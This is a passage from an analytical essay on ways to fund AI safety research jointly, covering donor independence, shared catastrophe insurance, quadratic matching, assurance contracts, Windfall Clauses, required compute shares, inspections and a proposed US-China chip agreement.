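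The donors' defenders can point out that a shareholder who gives money away has much less control over researchers than a company that pays them directly. Pollard reports that Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. Coefficient has also promised a malaria charity future equity from its own AI and biosecurity investments, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). These steps weaken the motive of private profit, but Coefficient still has a reason to want its AI investments to do well, because a cause it cares about will benefit. The possible bias also differs from case to case. A group funded from Anthropic shares might be too gentle with Anthropic but too harsh on Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI.

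Another, more practical defence is that much of this research would not exist without these donors. Government programmes are small, and companies seldom pay for work that might embarrass them. Coefficient gave Resolution $160 million even though it knew Resolution might announce that alignment was very hard.

The political theorist Rob Reich debated the new AI fortunes with Berger in July 2026 (introduced in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*). His book *Just Giving* argues more broadly that foundations let rich people exercise power over public matters without answering to voters or customers. He thinks foundations can justify this power by funding long-term experiments that governments and companies avoid. Work like Resolution's fits that description well. Letting donors decide who investigates AI companies after an accident is harder to justify, because that is closer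 to a job for a public authority.

Researchers often try to protect their independence by having several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* cites this as one advantage of the group's 2025 funding. But FAR.AI's main supporters included Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI companies' own AI Safety Fund, which could all have less to give if AI shares crashed. A group is better protected by a funder whose money doesn't come from AI, or by a donor who sells their AI shares and hands over several years' funding before the group starts looking for faults.

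## Making AI companies pay for research jointly

If the five AI companies each paid $2 million for the $10 million study, each would gain more than it spent, and the study would not need a grant, a prize or a gift. But the companies are unlikely to keep a promise to pay, because each would do better by leaving the other four to pay.

Voluntary promises in this area have a poor record. OpenAI gave one of its safety teams only a fraction of the compute it had promised in 2023, and later disbanded the team. Gan points out that the White House accord of September 2026 sets no penalties. An agreement to share costs therefore needs to be backed by law or by a contract that makes refusing unattractive.

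### Compulsory insurance through a shared insurer

A government could require the leading AI companies to insure against catastrophes, and design the rule so that they all end up with the same insurer. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, argues that this would in effect force them into "a joint venture on safety R&D".

An insurer saves money when research prevents accidents. If it covers only one AI company, it saves on only that company's claims, and competing insurers can use the finding to offer lower premiums. A shared insurer keeps the whole saving. Suppose it covers all five companies for up to $2 billion each. The $10 million study would pay for itself in a year if it cut each company's chance of a full claim that year by 0.1 percentage points:

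5 × $2 billion × 0.1% = $10 million

An insurer with only one of the companies as a customer would need a cut five times as large.

Trout would apply the rule to a few companies and a few kinds of catastrophe, and would require cover of about $2 billion or more. Companies could not use "pure captives", which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent. Otherwise the largest companies would insure themselves, and nobody would pool anything.

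Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell policies much above $500 million, which Trout sees as an opportunity. The government could encourage the AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. It could also threaten that, if the AI companies didn't form one, it would make insurance firms set up a joint underwriting association, in which insurers share a risk that none of them wants alone. A mutual returns any surplus to its members, so the AI companies would pay less for insurance and have more reason to fund research that prevents claims.

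The American nuclear power industry set the precedent after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when operators realised that one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them. They set up an institute that inspects plants, does research and spreads good practice. The industry's mutual insurer sells only to the institute's members and uses its inspections to help set premiums. The institute once got two top executives at a plant owner fired by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator.

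That regulator can also revoke licences, which gives the institute much of its power. An AI mutual would probably need similar support. It would also have a harder job, because nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate regions, while AI companies compete for the same customers and have more secrets to protect. Insurance didn't prevent the Three Mile Island accident, even though the plant's operator already had liability cover from another specialised nuclear insurer.

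A shared insurer wouldn't necessarily fund the right research. Its losses stop at $2 billion per company, so, like the companies, it has no extra financial reason to prevent the largest disasters. Trout also expects insurers to ignore speculative new ways of building AI that don't affect their customers' existing products. They would be more likely to pay for tests of dangerous capabilities or methods for controlling AI agents.

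If courts award damages only when a company falls short of normal industry practice, research that raises the standard exposes companies that are slow to adopt it to lawsuits, and the shared insurer has to pay. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

By late 2025 several start-ups and established insurers, including Munich Re, were selling AI insurance, but it covered only small and medium-sized accidents. Policies like these do little to encourage research on catastrophes.

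### Government matching by quadratic finance

A government could instead let companies choose which research to support and add to what they give. Trout (2024) proposed this in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, as part of a scheme in which the government would cover disasters too large for any insurer. For each large training run, AI companies would pay a fee based on a regular survey of experts about the risks. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward experts for answers that turned out to be more common than the experts had predicted. The government would use some of the fees to match companies' gifts to safety research.

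The matching formula, called quadratic finance, comes from a 2019 paper by Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl:

project's total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ is the first company's gift and n is the number of companies that give. If five companies give $0.4 million each, the project receives $10 million, of which the government pays $8 million. If one company gives $2 million and the others give nothing, the project receives $2 million.

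Without matching, a company gives until another dollar of research is worth a dollar to it. Under the formula, when five companies give equal amounts, an extra dollar from one of them adds five dollars to the project. Each therefore keeps giving until another dollar of research is worth only 20 cents to it. At that point another dollar of research is worth 5 × 20 cents, or one dollar, to the five together, which meets Samuelson's condition for supplying the right amount of a public good.

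The result is less neat for research that companies must fund completely or not at all. Two companies could secure the $10 million study by giving $2.5 million each, and each would gain $500,000, so the other three might wait for them to do it. The formula also counts only the benefits to those who give, which leaves out the $85 million in benefits to outsiders. Trout relies on the fee to account for those benefits. If a company pays more when its models endanger the public, research that reduces the danger is worth more to it.

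The formula is very vulnerable to cheating. Splitting a sum into n equal gifts from apparently different donors multiplies the project's total by n. A company that split $2 million equally among 50 front organisations would get $100 million for its project. The government could prevent most of this by matching gifts only from companies that pay the fee.

Collusion is harder to prevent. Suppose each of the five companies has $2 million to give and a favourite project that is worthless to the other four. If each supports only its own project, every project gets $2 million. If they agree to split their money equally among all five projects, every project gets $10 million, and the government pays $40 million of the $50 million total. An official who sees five gifts of $0.4 million to the same project can't tell whether the companies value the research or are trading favours. Five companies could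 also organise such a deal more easily than thousands of small donors could.

Trout acknowledges that the scheme would need defences against collusion and fraud, and more testing. Gitcoin, an online platform that funds open-source software, has used quadratic matching since 2019 and has had to deal with donors who pose as several people. That experience is useful, but it is weaker evidence of how a handful of large companies would behave.

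### Contracts that bind only if enough others sign

Companies could avoid some of these problems with a contract under which nobody pays unless all five sign. But a company that expects another to refuse has no particular reason to sign. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed paying the signers if too few people sign. Suppose a donor offers the five companies such a contract. If all of them sign, each pays $2.1 million towards the study. If any of them refuses, nobody pays and the donor gives each signer $100,000.

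| | The other four sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The company signs | Gains $900,000 | Gains $100,000 |
| The company refuses | Gains nothing | Gains nothing |

Signing is better in both cases, so all five should sign. The donor would then collect $10.5 million, which more than covers the study. If the plan failed, the donor would lose at most $400,000, far less than the price of the study.

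The weak point is the assumption that a company gains nothing if it refuses while the other four sign. As with any all-or-nothing contract, those four could drop the condition and fund the study themselves. The donor has to convince the companies that one refusal would end the project, which is difficult when the donor obviously wants the study done. Lowering the target to four signatures doesn't help, because the fifth company could then refuse to pay and still benefit from the study.

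*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies a similar condition to the race between AI companies. Under a Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a company promises to donate a large share of any extremely large profits from AI. In the paper's version, the promise binds only if every competitor has signed.

They add the clause to an earlier model of a race, in which a company can take more care but loses speed by doing so. The leader can be careful only up to the point where the company in second place would gain by cutting corners and overtaking it. This gives:

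chance of avoiding disaster = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 100%

The lead is the gap between the top two companies, as a fraction of the speed a company would give up to be completely safe. The number e measures how much a company minds losing. It ranges from 0, if the company considers a rival's safe victory as good as its own, to 1, if it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose winning is worth $100 billion, a rival's safe victory is worth $50 billion to the loser, and the lead is 0.2. Then e is 0.5, and the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40%. Now suppose every company has promised to donate 75% of the prize to causes that it values half as much as its own profits:

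| | No clause | 75% clause |
|---|---|---|
| Value of winning safely | $100 billion | $62.5 billion |
| Value to the loser of a rival's safe victory | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Chance of avoiding disaster | 40% | 100% |
| Leader's average gain | $40 billion | $62.5 billion |

Losing is now only 20% worse than winning, so e falls to 0.2 and the second company no longer has a reason to cut corners on safety. The leader is better off even though it gives away three-quarters of the prize, because it is now certain to avoid disaster.

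Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to sign when the race is more dangerous, and that early signers usually have no reason to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. However, a leader that would be completely safe anyway gains nothing by signing. The winner might also become powerful enough to disrupt any court case about the money it owes.

Even if everyone honoured the clause, it wouldn't pay for the $10 million study, because the money would go to good causes in general and arrive only after someone had won the race. The clause is better seen as a way to reduce the pressure for speed. AI companies have so far made large promises separately, such as Anthropic's planned public-benefit fund. Such a promise doesn't depend on rivals making the same one, so it does little to change how the companies compete.

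### Required shares of budgets or compute

A law requiring the five companies to spend a fixed share of their budgets on safety might make them fund a study that costs more than it is worth to them, which a contract won't do.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They cited estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They didn't say how to enforce the share, and companies could relabel other research as safety work to meet it, as they could with a tax credit. A spending rule also doesn't make companies do the research jointly. Five companies might each do the $10 million study in secret, spending $50 million in total on a result that one of them could have published.

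In August 2026, the AI Futures Project tried to solve both problems with what it called tentative proposals. They included the 25% minimum share of compute for published safety research, which companies could also meet by donating compute to outside non-profits. The project was responding to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published a week earlier in which AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and senior scientists at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to Fortune (2026).

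Publication is meant to spare officials from judging which research counts as safety. If a company used this compute for capability research, it would have to share the results with its rivals. The AI Futures Project would introduce the rule gradually:

1. Start with a share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies in effect spent all of it on capability.
2. Require companies to publish the results and code, apart from approved exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's design.
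3. Let researchers ask outside auditors for further exceptions, while the auditors make sure that any progress on capability becomes public.
4. Raise the share to about 25% once the research is improving safety without advancing capability too much.

Publication weakens the motive to cheat but doesn't remove it. A company that must use the compute anyway will choose the published project that is worth the most to it. If a capability project would still be worth $2 million after rivals had copied it, and a safety project only $1 million, the company would choose the capability project. Strict publication rules may also lead companies to keep their best code out of the safety experiments, making the results less relevant to their newest models.

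A fixed share can also work less well when safety research advances capability. Gan modelled a regulator that sets the shares of compute before knowing how safety research works, and compared 13 possibilities for how it works. In the ten where safety research didn't advance capability, the regulator's ignorance raised the risk of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points at the main budget. In the other three, it raised the risk by up to 5.9 points.

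A 25% share would be a large increase. Gan cites an estimate that research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If safety gets about 6% of that, it gets less than 4% of the company's compute, and the proposal would increase its share about sevenfold. The AI Futures Project recommends a pilot with a share between 5% and 20%.

### Control of the research, foreign companies and inspections

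These arrangements differ in who chooses the research, whom they can reach and what an inspector would have to check.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the research | Companies abroad | What inspectors check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared insurer | The insurer, which AI companies own if it is a mutual | A government can require a policy from any company that sells in its market | The size of the policy, its exclusions and the insurer's finances |
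| Quadratic finance | Companies, through their gifts; the government chooses which risks the survey covers | They pay the fee only if the government can reach them | The size of training runs and the true source of each gift |
| Conditional contract | Whoever writes the contract | They can sign, or use published findings for free; a Windfall Clause fails if any competitor refuses | Payments, and profits under a Windfall Clause |
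| Required share | Each company, or the non-profits it donates to | They escape unless their own governments have a similar rule | How companies use their compute and what they publish |

Most of these arrangements give the companies a lot of influence over the research. A mutual owned by AI companies may be reluctant to pay for a study that shows their products are unsafe, and companies are unlikely to fund a project that could embarrass them. Donating compute to non-profits would help by giving independent researchers the computing power they often lack, provided that the companies couldn't choose only the friendliest groups.

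Inspectors can easily check whether a company has paid its premium or its share of a contract, but it is harder to check how the company uses its compute. As Gan notes, cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or running one, but it is more difficult to tell safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project proposes placing auditors inside companies, with about the same access as employees, and protecting whistleblowers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already had similar access at Anthropic.

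Leaving foreign companies out matters little when the payment is small. If a Chinese company uses the $10 million study without paying, its models become safer and the American companies lose almost nothing. The American companies have more to lose if they must give up a quarter of their compute while foreign rivals keep all of theirs. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies are four to eight months ahead of China's. It thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped improving their models altogether, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. This leaves limited time for a domestic rule.

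The AI Futures Project would prefer an agreement with China, which it describes in a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, the United States and China would locate about 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both could inspect. Other countries would follow the rules in return for access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. The monitoring technology would take another one to two years to develop.

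The plan would also require data centres that train the most advanced models to publish their work, including alignment techniques, as 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains. No company in either country could then keep a safety method from its rivals. But companies would have even less reason to pay for research if they had to give away the results, so the agreement would still need a spending requirement or public money. In the meantime, IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its existing talks with China to develop joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance.
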